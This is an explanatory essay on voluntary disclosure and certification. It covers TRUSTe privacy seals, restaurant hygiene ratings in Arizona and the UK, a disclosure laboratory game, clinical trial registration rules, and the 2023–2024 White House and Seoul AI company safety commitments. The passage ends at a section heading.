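In the late 1990s, websites began displaying seals to reassure visitors about privacy. The best known came from TRUSTe, an American organisation that charged sites up to $7,999 a year. To assess sites, it relied mainly on their descriptions of their own practices and on complaints from users. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints between January 2003 and the time of Edelman's research, and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

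*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's members with other popular websites, about half a million sites in all. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. It entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

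The same data covered a rival seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles complaints about companies. BBBOnLine required companies to have a satisfactory complaints record and belong to a local bureau, which had its own entry rules. The percentages in the table are calculated from Edelman's counts.

| | Uptake among trustworthy sites | Uptake among untrustworthy sites | Share of sealed sites that were untrustworthy |
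|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 874 of 516,183 (0.17%) | 50 of 13,198 (0.38%) | 5.4% |
| BBBOnLine | 284 of 516,182 (0.06%) | 3 of 13,199 (0.02%) | 1.0% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, of which only 2.5 percent were untrustworthy. This is adverse selection, because worse sites were more likely to carry the seal. Most members were still harmless, and they included eBay and Microsoft. But a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal. The lack of a seal didn't help visitors identify untrustworthy sites, since over 99 percent of trustworthy sites didn't have one either.

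A site with sign-up forms and downloads can fail more of SiteAdvisor's tests than a simple page, and such sites may be more likely to want a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with those features, and TRUSTe members still did worse. BBBOnLine's members looked better than average in the main comparison, but there were too few of them for the difference to be statistically significant.

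Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can stay trusted because users learn slowly, which lets worse sites exploit the good name that reputable early members gave it. TRUSTe's old membership lists fit this account. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 1.8 percent of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006. The last figure is below 5.4 percent because it includes less popular sites. The trend is approximate because Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

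TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. This can be true without contradicting Edelman, because TRUSTe's standards mostly concerned what a site disclosed about its use of personal data and did not limit how many emails it sent. One certified site, Maxmoolah, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share addresses, and a single sign-up there led to 485 emails a week.

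BBBOnLine's stricter checks kept its membership small. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applications and later closed the programme to new applicants. Edelman takes this as a sign that careful checking would be hard to extend to the whole web.

In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, endorsed private seals as an alternative to broad privacy regulation. In November 2014 it brought a case against TRUSTe for deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had said publicly that it rechecked certified companies every year, but the FTC alleged that it skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013. The FTC also objected that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. Most of the missed checks came after Edelman collected the data, so they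 can't explain why worse sites had already joined, but they do show that TRUSTe failed to apply even its own modest checks consistently.

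## Restaurant hygiene grades: what a missing mark reveals

Edelman could judge websites without a privacy seal only because SiteAdvisor had tested them. Food inspectors provide similar evidence about restaurants because they visit every one. In some places, the owner then decides whether to show customers the result. Showing it is free and the inspection happens either way, so neither the price nor the difficulty of an audit can explain why an owner withholds it. Restaurants are therefore a good test of unravelling, the prediction that all but the worst will disclose their results.

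### Grades in Maricopa County

Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, inspects each restaurant twice a year without warning. In October 2011 it introduced letter grades from A to D and let restaurants choose whether to participate. The inspector asks the manager on arrival whether to participate, before looking at the kitchen. If the manager agrees, the county posts the grade on its website and gives the restaurant a grade card, which it can choose whether to display. If the manager declines, the website shows "not participating".

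The county publishes every violation and the rules for turning violations into a grade, whether or not a restaurant displays its grade. To earn an A, a kitchen must have at most three minor violations and none in the two more serious categories, which cover things like cooking temperatures, handwashing and staff training. A patient customer or a researcher can therefore work out the grade of a restaurant that doesn't display it.

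*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) did this for about 65,000 routine inspections up to March 2013. Managers had agreed to post the grade in 58 percent of them. The percentages in the table are calculated from the study's counts.

| Grade earned | Inspections | Share posted | Share of all posted grades | Share of all unposted grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,090 | 66% | 70% | 49% |
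| B | 19,358 | 49% | 25% | 36% |
| C or D | 5,681 | 30% | 5% | 14% |

Better restaurants were more likely to post their grades, as the theory predicts. But almost half of the restaurants that didn't post would have earned an A. The share that posted also fell slightly over the first 18 months, when it should have risen as customers learned to distrust restaurants that didn't post.

Managers had to decide whether to post a grade before they knew what it was, but they could make a reasonable guess. Restaurants that earned an A earned another at the next inspection 73 percent of the time. Managers also tended to repeat their last choice. After posting once, 81 percent posted again, and after declining once, 71 percent declined again.

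### Why the cleanest kitchens posted less

Bederson and colleagues then used each restaurant's latest inspection to split every grade into a stronger and a weaker group. The stronger A restaurants had no violations, and 60 percent of them posted their grade. Among the weaker A restaurants, which had one to three minor violations, 67 percent posted. Below that the rate fell steadily, from 47 percent for the stronger Bs to 23 percent for the weakest restaurants.

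Bederson and colleagues attribute the dip at the top to *countersignalling*, which means that someone stays silent because their quality is already known and a mark would group them with the middling. The expense or trouble of disclosing a grade can't alone explain the dip, because it should deter the worst restaurants first. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To set out the theory of countersignalling in 2002 with the example of job applicants. Good exam results separate strong and middling applicants from weak ones, but not from each other. A strong applicant who expects a glowing reference can leave the results out, while a middling one can't be sure of the reference and has to mention them.

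An invented example shows how the same logic applies to restaurants. Customers would pay an extra $10 to eat at an excellent restaurant, $6 at a decent one and nothing at a poor one. Excellent and decent restaurants both earn an A, and poor ones earn a B. Customers also read reviews, which are always good for excellent restaurants, always bad for poor ones, and good half the time for decent ones. Customers expect only decent restaurants to post an A.

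| | Extra payment if it posts | Extra payment if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent restaurant | $6 | $10 |
| Decent restaurant | $6 | $5 on average |
| Poor restaurant | $0 | $0 |

Customers assume a restaurant with good reviews and no posted grade is excellent, so an excellent restaurant would lose $4 by posting. A decent restaurant that stayed silent would get $10 if its reviews were good and nothing if they were bad, so it does better to post and get a certain $6. Nobody gains by switching. But if decent restaurants got good reviews more than 60 percent of the time, they would do better to stay silent too, and customers could no longer identify the best restaurants by their silence.

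Bederson and colleagues used the review site Yelp as the second source of information. Among A restaurants listed there, 46 percent of those that didn't post their grade had more than 60 reviews, compared with 23 percent of those that did. The restaurants that didn't post also had better ratings. After adjusting for inspection history and other factors, the study's estimates imply that being popular on Yelp made a spotless restaurant about 22 percentage points less likely to post, but made one with a weaker A about 5 points more likely to.

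Several other explanations fit the data less well. One is that cautious managers don't post an A because they fear a bad inspection later, but the A restaurants that didn't post had slightly steadier records than those that did. Another is that managers worry that posting an A now would make not posting a worse grade later look suspicious, but restaurants whose last posted grade was an A were much more likely to post the next one.

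Customers' attention seems to have made restaurants somewhat more likely to post their grades. Local newspapers covered the scheme when it began, and 58 percent of the restaurants inspected in its first three months posted at their latest inspection, compared with 52 percent of the rest. This helps explain why some restaurants posted and others didn't, but not why restaurants with spotless kitchens posted less often than those with slight flaws.

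Popular restaurants may have had no need for a grade because customers already trusted them, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Bederson and colleagues answer that well-reviewed B restaurants should then have posted their grades less often too, and they did not. That is a reasonable reply, but countersignalling also requires customers to notice a missing grade and think better of the restaurant for it, and nobody asked diners in Phoenix whether they did.

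Countersignalling also explains only a small part of why restaurants didn't post their grades. If spotless restaurants had posted as often as the other A restaurants, the county's overall posting rate would have risen by only about three percentage points. Bederson and colleagues say they don't know why a third of the weaker A restaurants didn't post. One possibility is that the manager was out when the inspector visited, and the staff declined by default.

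### Voluntary display in England, compulsory display next door

More businesses display their ratings when the law requires it, as a comparison within the United Kingdom shows. The Food Standards Agency, a government department, launched the Food Hygiene Rating Scheme in 2010. Local inspectors rate each business that sells food to the public from 0 ("urgent improvement necessary") to 5 ("very good"), and the business gets a sticker showing its rating. Wales made display compulsory in 2013 and Northern Ireland in 2016, while England only encourages it. Anyone can look up a rating on the agency's website.

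In late 2025 the agency sent mystery shoppers to 1,336 businesses. They saw a sticker at 95 percent of those in Wales, 92 percent in Northern Ireland and 70 percent in England. Businesses with a 3 were about as likely to display their rating as those with a 5 in Wales and Northern Ireland, but in England the rating made a large difference. The table compares these results with an audit from around 2019, described in Food Safety News' *Only a quarter of firms with low hygiene ratings display scores*.

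| Rating | English businesses displaying, around 2019 | English businesses displaying, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Almost 75% | 81% |
| 4 | 45% | 51% |
| 3 | 31% | 29% |
| 0 to 2 | 25% | 18% |

Display in England rose from 55 percent of businesses in 2017 to 72 percent in 2024, before dipping to 70 percent. If unravelling were at work, display should then spread to businesses with lower ratings, but there is little sign of this below a rating of 4. However, the shares for lower ratings come from small samples and fluctuate. Food Safety News' *Upward trend of hygiene rating display continues in England* (2025) gives 38 percent for businesses with a 3 in 2024, and the 2025 figure of 29 percent comes from only 37 businesses.

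The law is the most likely reason for the high rate of display at the door in Wales. The duty to display a sticker applies to the premises, not to websites, and only 8 percent of Welsh businesses with a website showed their rating on it, compared with 9 percent in England and 2 percent in Northern Ireland. If Welsh businesses displayed more at the door because they cared more about the scheme, they would probably also show their ratings online more often than English businesses do. The low online rates are further evidence against unravelling, since most businesses have a 5 and could add it to a web page at almost no cost.

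The agency also telephoned 450 English businesses, and 86 percent of those with a rating claimed to display it clearly, compared with the 70 percent that the shoppers found. Among the 73 that admitted they did not, 26 percent said they had nowhere suitable to put the sticker, 18 percent said they had never received one, and 12 percent thought it wasn't relevant to their business. When the agency asked what would encourage them to display their rating, the most common answer, from 20 percent, was a better rating.

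These practical reasons are probably true for some businesses. But a shortage of window space should affect a café with a 5 as much as a café with a 3, and the café with a 5 is almost three times as likely to display its rating. Pride or embarrassment must therefore explain much of the difference. In England, 47 percent of businesses said 5 was the lowest rating good enough to display, and another 42 percent said 4.

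In England, 86 percent of businesses said compulsory display would be a good thing, including 59 percent of those rated 3 or lower. A business can support the rule and still hide its own rating while display is voluntary. A 3 looks poor when only businesses with a 5 put up stickers, but it looks better once the café next door has to show a 1.

### Old stickers in the window

Only about 3 percent of English businesses have a rating of 0, 1 or 2, so an ordinary audit finds few of them. In 2025 the agency therefore ran a separate audit of 413 of these businesses. The auditors saw stickers at 71, and only one was valid, a 2 displayed by a business rated 2.

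Of the stickers on display, 42 percent showed a 5 and 37 percent showed a 4. Apart from the one valid sticker and a few that read "awaiting inspection", every sticker overstated the business's rating. The agency checked its records and concluded that most came from an earlier inspection with a better result. Some owners may just have been slow to change them. Ratings at this level can change quickly, and the agency had to exclude 52 businesses that had improved to at least a 3 before the auditors arrived. Slowness alone would also leave some businesses displaying a rating that was too low. None did in this audit, partly because it covered only businesses at the bottom of the scale, which could hardly display a rating lower than their own.

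One condition for unravelling is that a seller may hide bad news but cannot misrepresent it. Old stickers break this condition, because a business that drops from 5 to 1 can leave the 5 up instead of showing the 1 or nothing. This is uncommon across all English businesses, and 95 percent of the stickers in the main audit were correct.

Compulsory display makes low-rated businesses much more likely to show their ratings. The main audit included 25 low-rated businesses in Wales and Northern Ireland, where the law requires display, and 20 of them displayed a sticker. The agency's count of incorrect stickers implies that at least 15 of those 20 showed the true rating. The sample is small, but only one of 413 English businesses displayed a valid sticker, and the difference is too large to be chance.

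### What a diner can infer from an empty window

The English figures make it possible to work out how worried a diner should be when a restaurant has no sticker. About 3 percent of businesses are low-rated, and the agency found that 82 percent of those display nothing. Among all English businesses, 30 percent display nothing. The chance that a business without a sticker is low-rated is therefore

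0.82 × 0.03 ÷ 0.30 = 0.082, or about 8 percent.

The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 businesses.

| | Shows a sticker | Shows none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 0 to 2 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Rated 3 to 5 | 695 | 275 | 970 |
| **Total** | **700** | **300** | **1,000** |

A missing sticker thus raises the chance of a low rating from 3 percent to about 8 percent, while a sticker of any kind lowers it to less than 1 percent. Still, 275 of the 300 businesses without a sticker have a rating of at least 3. Roughly half of the 300 have a 5, since about 77 percent of the English businesses in the agency's survey held the top rating and 19 percent of those showed no sticker. In Maricopa, too, about half of the restaurants that showed no grade had the top one, and a missing grade raised the chance of a C or D from 9 percent to 14 percent.

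A missing sticker is weak evidence of poor hygiene because so many good businesses don't display one for unrelated reasons. Suppose 95 percent of businesses rated 3 or better displayed a sticker, while low-rated businesses left theirs off as often as they do now. Only about 73 businesses in 1,000 would then have no sticker on display, and 25 of them would be low-rated. The chance that a business without a sticker had a low rating would rise to about a third, giving an owner with a 3 a much stronger reason to display it.

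In Wales, where display is compulsory, 5 percent of businesses show no sticker. Of the 19 low-rated Welsh businesses in the audit, three, or 16 percent, show none. If 3 percent of Welsh businesses are low-rated, as in England, a Welsh business without a sticker has about a 9 percent chance of having a low rating, close to the English figure. The true chance could be much lower or higher, because this estimate relies on only 19 low-rated businesses. The clearer difference is that Welsh diners seldom have to guess a business's rating. Out of every 1,000 businesses, about five low-rated ones would have no sticker in Wales, compared with 25 in England.

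Many diners are already suspicious of a business that doesn't display its rating. Shillitoe, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme (FHRS)*, report a survey of 4,804 adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Among those who had heard of the scheme, 58 percent said they would be less likely to eat somewhere without a sticker at the entrance, and 49 percent said they would be concerned that the business was hiding a low rating. This concern was more common in Wales (59 percent) and Northern Ireland (56 percent) than in England (48 percent). Worrying about an 8 percent chance is not unreasonable, especially for someone who is pregnant or frail, and looking up the rating takes a minute.

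Despite this suspicion, owners can still gain by hiding a bad rating. In the same survey, 82 percent said they would not eat at a place displaying a 2. But in a 2019 survey described by Food Safety News, almost half said they would buy food from a business with no sticker. An owner with a 2 therefore loses more customers by showing the rating than by hiding it. The choice is closer for an owner with a 3, since 60 percent of diners said they would accept that rating. These comparisons are rough because the surveys are five years apart and people don't always do what they tell an interviewer.

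Businesses also lose little by not displaying a rating when customers don't look for one. In the 2019 survey, only 10 percent said they considered the hygiene rating when deciding where to eat. More people now check ratings. In the Food Standards Agency's latest survey, 55 percent had done so, up from 41 to 44 percent over the previous four years.

### Silence in a laboratory game

A restaurant might not display its hygiene grade for many reasons, from losing the sticker to having loyal customers. To rule out such reasons, Jin and colleagues tested unravelling with 324 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each participant played 45 rounds in anonymous pairs that changed every round.

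In each pair, the computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was, and senders earned more the higher the receiver guessed. Everyone knew these rules and that all five numbers were equally likely. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should reveal it, and receivers should treat silence as a 1.

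| Secret number | Share of senders who revealed it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 44.5% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 5 | 95% |

Unravelling worked for the high numbers but stalled at 2, because receivers guessed too high when senders stayed silent. In the sessions where players never learned the outcome of a round, silent senders' numbers averaged about 1.8, but receivers guessed about 2.3. A sender with a 2 therefore did better on average by staying silent. Senders seem to have understood this, since their estimates of receivers' guesses were accurate on average.

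In other sessions, players learned the true number, the receiver's guess and their own earnings after every round. With this feedback, receivers overrated silent senders by only 0.2 on average, and by almost nothing in the last 15 rounds. Their average guess for a silent sender fell below 2, so senders with a 2 no longer earned more by hiding it, and the share who revealed a 2 rose to 50 percent.

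Other changes did not correct the receivers' generosity. They did about as badly when the stakes for a single decision were ten times higher. Letting people play both roles without feedback made little difference, even though many had themselves hidden low numbers as senders. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues also showed some players how often senders had revealed each number, but the players' guesses did not improve over five more rounds.

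This suggests that publishing figures on who hides their hygiene ratings would do little to change how diners react to a window with no rating, although the players had only five rounds to adjust. Diners rarely get the kind of feedback that worked in the laboratory. A meal from a dirty kitchen usually makes nobody ill, and a customer who does fall ill may blame something else.

The game helps explain why businesses with poor ratings can get away with staying silent, but not why businesses with good ratings stay silent too. Only 5 percent of senders with the highest number hid it, whereas 19 percent of English businesses with a rating of 5 display nothing and 40 percent of Maricopa's spotless restaurants declined to post their grade. Senders could reveal their number with one click, and receivers had no reviews to consult, so the experiment did not reproduce the inconvenience of disclosure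 or the conditions for countersignalling.

### Companies that hide a certificate

Publicizing good news can also be risky. In *Strategic Silence*, Carlos and Lewis (2017) studied companies in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of large companies with strong records on environmental and social issues. Some chose not to mention their membership, even though it should be good publicity.

Carlos and Lewis followed the companies over several years and found that they were less likely to publicise their membership when they faced a threat to their reputation that directly contradicted it. They call this avoiding the appearance of hypocrisy. For example, a manufacturer accused of polluting a river would invite ridicule by advertising its place on a sustainability list, but would run less risk if it were accused of overcharging customers.

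Their findings suggest that companies felt this fear more when they were already known for good environmental conduct, and when the audience understood and valued the certificate. Both would normally be reasons to advertise it. A mark the public takes seriously usually brings a company more credit, but it also gives critics a standard to hold the company to when something goes wrong.

These companies kept quiet because they expected criticism, whereas Maricopa's popular restaurants relied on customers to think well of them anyway. Outsiders see the same silence in both cases.

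## Clinical trial registration: a registry that filled when journals required it

Medical journals got researchers to register clinical trials by refusing to publish unregistered ones. ClinicalTrials.gov, a free public registry run by the US National Library of Medicine, had accepted trials from anywhere in the world since 2000. It held about 13,000 entries in May 2005 and almost 23,000 that October, a month after the journals' deadline.

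### Trials that disappear

People who volunteer for a trial accept risk because they expect the results to help others. In *Clinical Trial Registration* (2004), the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) argued that researchers therefore owe them an honest report, starting with the fact that the trial exists. If a company runs two trials of a drug and publishes only the one that went well, doctors will overestimate the drug. Zarin, Ide and colleagues, in *Issues in the Registration of Clinical Trials*, add that hidden results can harm future volunteers, who enroll without knowing what happened to earlier ones.

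Researchers can also mislead readers by switching outcomes. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of looking significantly better than a placebo on any one measure, such as pain or sleep. If researchers test 20 independent measures, the chance that the drug looks significantly better on at least one is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent. They can then present that measure as the one they had planned to study.

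Registering a trial before the first patient enrols makes it easier to detect unpublished results and changes to the main outcome. Anyone can ask what became of a registered trial, and can compare the main outcome in the registry with the one in the published paper.

### A narrow law and vague entries

A 1997 US law led to the registry's creation. The law required sponsors to register a trial only if the trial tested whether a treatment worked for a serious or life-threatening condition and was run under the application that a company files before giving people an unapproved drug. Registration was voluntary for most other trials.

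*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the registry held 11,025 trials of treatments on 20 May 2005. US federal agencies had registered 79 percent of them, while universities, foundations and similar bodies around the world had registered only 273.

Some companies registered trials without revealing what they were testing. Merck gave the treatment's name as something like "investigational drug" in 120 of its 132 entries. GlaxoSmithKline did the same in about half of its entries and Pfizer in 29 percent. The law required a name but didn't specify how informative it had to be, so the registry's staff could do little about vague names.

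### The September deadline

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its 11 member journals, which included *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, would consider a trial for publication only if its researchers had registered it. Trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 had to be registered before the first patient joined. Trials already under way had to be registered by 13 September 2005. The editors exempted early tests of toxicity and of how the body processes a drug.

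The table shows the number of entries before and after the deadline. The changes are calculated from Zarin and colleagues' counts.

| Registered by | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 | +13% |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 | +129% |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 | About 18 times as many |
| Observational studies, all sources | 2,128 | 3,359 | +58% |
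| **Total** | **13,153** | **22,714** | **+73%** |

Sponsors were also under pressure from the public, angered by safety scandals over Merck's painkiller Vioxx and GlaxoSmithKline's antidepressant Paxil, and from Congress, which was considering a stricter law. But much of the increase came in the weeks around 13 September, which points to the journals' rule as a cause. Companies' entries for trials run without a new-drug application, which the 1997 law didn't cover, also rose from 77 to 1,348.

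Registrations in Japan's main registry also had a peak around September 2005, which *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* attributes mainly to the ICMJE. They then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years. The deadline had brought in a backlog of trials already under way, so that summer's growth overstates how many new trials researchers would register in an ordinary month.

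Zarin and colleagues could not calculate what share of trials were registered because nobody knew how many were running. The American registry kept growing, and by July 2024 it covered more than 500,000 studies, most of which US law did not require to be registered, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

The entries also became more informative, at least where editors had complained. In May 2005, *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) criticised the "investigational drug" entries and warned that editors would treat a registration with uninformative fields as inadequate. By October, only one of Merck's 184 entries was still of this kind.

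Companies were less consistent about naming the primary outcome, the main result a trial is designed to measure. The ICMJE required it, but the registry let companies leave the field blank, and they did so in 24 percent of the trials they added that summer. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials and Novartis for 8 of 239. When the ten biggest drug companies did fill it in, only 31 percent of their entries gave both a specific measure and the time at which researchers would take it. A company could add the outcome later, but by then it might have seen some of the data.

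### Why the rule worked

Universities had registered so few trials, even though registration had been free for five years, because they had little to gain from it. Companies had reasons to avoid registering, since a public entry shows competitors what a company is working on and makes a bad result harder to hide.

An invented example shows how the rule changed a company's decision. A trial is equally likely to have a good or bad result. The company gains 100 from publishing a good result in a leading journal, and it never publishes a bad one. If the result is bad and the trial was registered, critics will notice that the result is missing, and the company loses 40.

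| | Registers the trial | Doesn't register |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | ½ × 100 − ½ × 40 = 30 | ½ × 100 = 50 |
| After the rule | 30 | 0 |

Before journals required registration, a company did better by keeping its trial off the registry. Under the requirement, it registers even though it still hopes to hide a bad result, because it has to decide before it knows the result. It can't remove the trial from the public record if the results are disappointing, whereas a restaurant that has just failed an inspection can take down its old sticker.

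The editors' decision to act together also mattered. If only one journal had adopted the rule, authors could have sent unregistered trials to its rivals, and the journal would have lost good papers. The rule was also easy to apply, because an editor could look up the entry and compare its date with the trial's start date. The journal HardwareX could check for an open hardware certificate just as easily, but it doesn't require one.

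In this example, the rule could fail if a respectable journal ignored it and accepted the paper. If publishing there were worth 60, staying off the registry would be worth 30, and the company would have no reason to prefer registering.

### Late registration and lenient journals

Many researchers now register their trials, but only after the trials have begun. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration policy*, Gopal, Wallach and colleagues (2018) examined 486 trials in ten leading American specialty journals. Researchers had registered 70 percent on time, allowing 30 days' grace, had registered 20 percent late, and had never registered the other 10 percent. In most of the late cases, they could have seen main-outcome data from the first patients before registering.

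On-time registration was rarer in less selective journals. *When are clinical trials registered?* (Harriman and Patel, 2016) found that only 31 percent of 108 trials published in the BMC series of journals in 2013 had been registered on time. On-time registration has since become more common. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025) found that, among registered trials at seven California universities, the on-time share rose from 52 percent of those completed in 2014 to 71 percent of those completed in 2017, the most recent in the study.

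The best recent figure for uptake comes from Britain. Researchers told the Health Research Authority (HRA) that they had registered or were registering 94 percent of the 1,346 trials approved in 2024, according to HRA's *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published* (2026). The HRA can count every trial that an ethics committee approves, including the unpublished trials that studies of journals miss. The figure relies on researchers' own reports and doesn't show how many trials they registered on time.

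A researcher who registers a trial late can often still publish in a good journal. In *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026) followed 176 trials that were submitted to *The BMJ*, a leading British journal, between 2019 and 2021 and had not been properly registered in advance. Researchers had registered 146 of them late, by a median of 193 days. Journals later published 155 of the 176, and 96 of those papers appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations. Only about one paper in six openly disclosed the problem.

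*The BMJ* also asked authors whether they had registered in advance. Of 72 authors of late-registered trials who answered, 60 wrongly said yes. Some may have misunderstood the question, but an editor who relied on the answers would have missed most of the late registrations.

The rule is harder to maintain across thousands of journals than it was among 11. More than 2,900 journals support the ICMJE's general guidelines, and one that rejects a late-registered trial may lose the paper to a competitor. The ICMJE used to list journals that said they followed its guidance. *Shoulder Arthroplasty Trials Are Infrequently Registered* notes that the ICMJE told these journals a listing "implies enforcement" of the registration policy. By April 2025 it no longer kept the list.

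Researchers sometimes register trials late without meaning to hide anything. Blanco and colleagues found late registration more often in trials that were small or reported no funding, where researchers may have had nobody to remind them. In Britain, companies registered 94 percent of their trials, compared with 84 percent for non-commercial sponsors.

### Results from unregistered trials

If researchers avoid the registry to manipulate results, unregistered trials should make treatments look better than registered ones do. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 322 trials from 67 Cochrane reviews, each of which pools trials on the same medical question. The study compared trials within each review, so that trials of heart drugs, for example, were not compared with trials of vaccines.

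The late and unregistered trials tended to find larger benefits. Their odds ratios, which measure how much a treatment changes the odds of an outcome, were on average 0.81 times those of trials registered on time. If on-time trials found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20 percent, the others would typically have found a cut of about 35 percent. But the difference may be due to chance, because the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.02, which includes 1, the value for no difference. A comparison of unregistered trials with all registered ones, including late ones, gave a similar ratio of 0.85 and was also inconclusive.

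Gopal and colleagues found a clearer difference. Among trials that tested a treatment against a comparison, 89 percent of the unregistered ones reported a favourable main result, against 64 percent of the registered ones. The sample included only 47 unregistered trials, so about 40 had favourable results and five did not. If the true success rate were 64 percent, 40 favourable results should have come with about 22 unfavourable ones. Researchers may have left the other unfavourable trials unpublished or switched their outcomes to make them look favourable.

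Unregistered trials may also be weaker for other reasons. In Dechartres and colleagues' sample, they had a median of 87 participants, compared with 242 for trials registered on time. They were also more likely to have unclear or inadequate methods for keeping staff from knowing which treatment the next patient would receive. Small or poorly run trials often exaggerate benefits even when nobody is hiding anything. Readers therefore have some reason to be more cautious about an unregistered trial, but not to assume its researchers were dishonest. Dechartres and colleagues thought even a statistically significant difference wouldn't have justified excluding such trials from reviews.

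These comparisons all use published trials, so they can't measure the harm from trials that researchers neither registered nor published, which were the editors' main concern.

### Registered but not reported

Registration shows that a trial took place, but not its results. In 2007 Congress required sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within 12 months of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine sponsors more than $11,500 a day for missing the deadline, according to the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, a guide to an Oxford University website that monitors compliance.

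In 2026 the FDA reported that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to be required to report results had none on the registry. The Oxford tracker showed 78 percent compliance in April 2025, so the two figures probably cover slightly different sets of trials. On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

The agency has rarely gone further. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight formal notices of noncompliance, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines. In October 2026, the FDA sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*). It had earlier rejected a petition to start fining offenders, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

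The gap is wider where the law didn't apply. Researchers registered nearly all recent British trials, but they told the HRA that they had posted results on a public registry for only 32 percent of the trials that ended in 2023. For another 24 percent, the HRA received no final report. At the California universities, where the American duty covered just 8 percent of trials, 46 percent had results on the registry. However, 81 percent of the California trials had reported results somewhere within five years, so an empty results page doesn't always mean that researchers kept the findings secret.

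Researchers have less reason to post a trial's results than to register it. Leading journals won't consider a paper unless the trial was registered, but the ICMJE's rule doesn't require researchers to post results afterwards. A company with a disappointing trial may not want to publish a paper at all, so journals can't pressure it by refusing to publish one.

Since 28 April 2026, British law has required sponsors of medicine trials to register them and publish a summary of results within 12 months of completion. The HRA also plans to name sponsors that have not published their results.

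## White House and Seoul AI commitments: most of those invited signed

The leading American AI developers signed the safety promises the White House requested in 2023, even though it attached no penalty for refusing. Medical editors, by contrast, could refuse to publish researchers who stayed off the registry. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July, and Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple became the 16th signatory in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence features.

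### Sixteen names on an invited list

The 16 companies that signed the White House commitments are a tiny fraction of the thousands of businesses that build AI products, but the White House chose whom to invite and never approached most of those businesses. It announced the companies that agreed and did not name any that declined, so the exact uptake is unknown. For uptake to be as low as half, 16 other companies would have had to decline, which is hard to believe when so few companies were training large general-purpose models.

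A stricter count would include comparable developers whether or not anyone invited them. Seven companies that signed a similar pledge in Seoul in 2024 were not on the White House list: xAI of the United States, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Adding them to the denominator gives 16 out of 23, or 70 percent.

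Six of the seven are foreign, and both xAI and Mistral were only a few months old in July 2023, so the absences probably reflect whom the White House invited. Apple's absence in 2023 is no more revealing, since it signed once it had a generative AI product to sell. Absence from an invitation-only list is even weaker evidence of bad conduct than a missing hygiene sticker at an English café, because the café has at least been offered a sticker.

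### Promises about models that did not exist yet

The three-page text contained eight commitments. Companies promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The remaining commitments were to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, research the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

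Signing required almost nothing of companies immediately. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Neither version applied to anything a signatory was already selling. A July signatory whose models trailed GPT-4 could also keep releasing new ones that its promise didn't cover.

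The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. The White House did not set up a way to check whether they did.

### What the signatories could show for it

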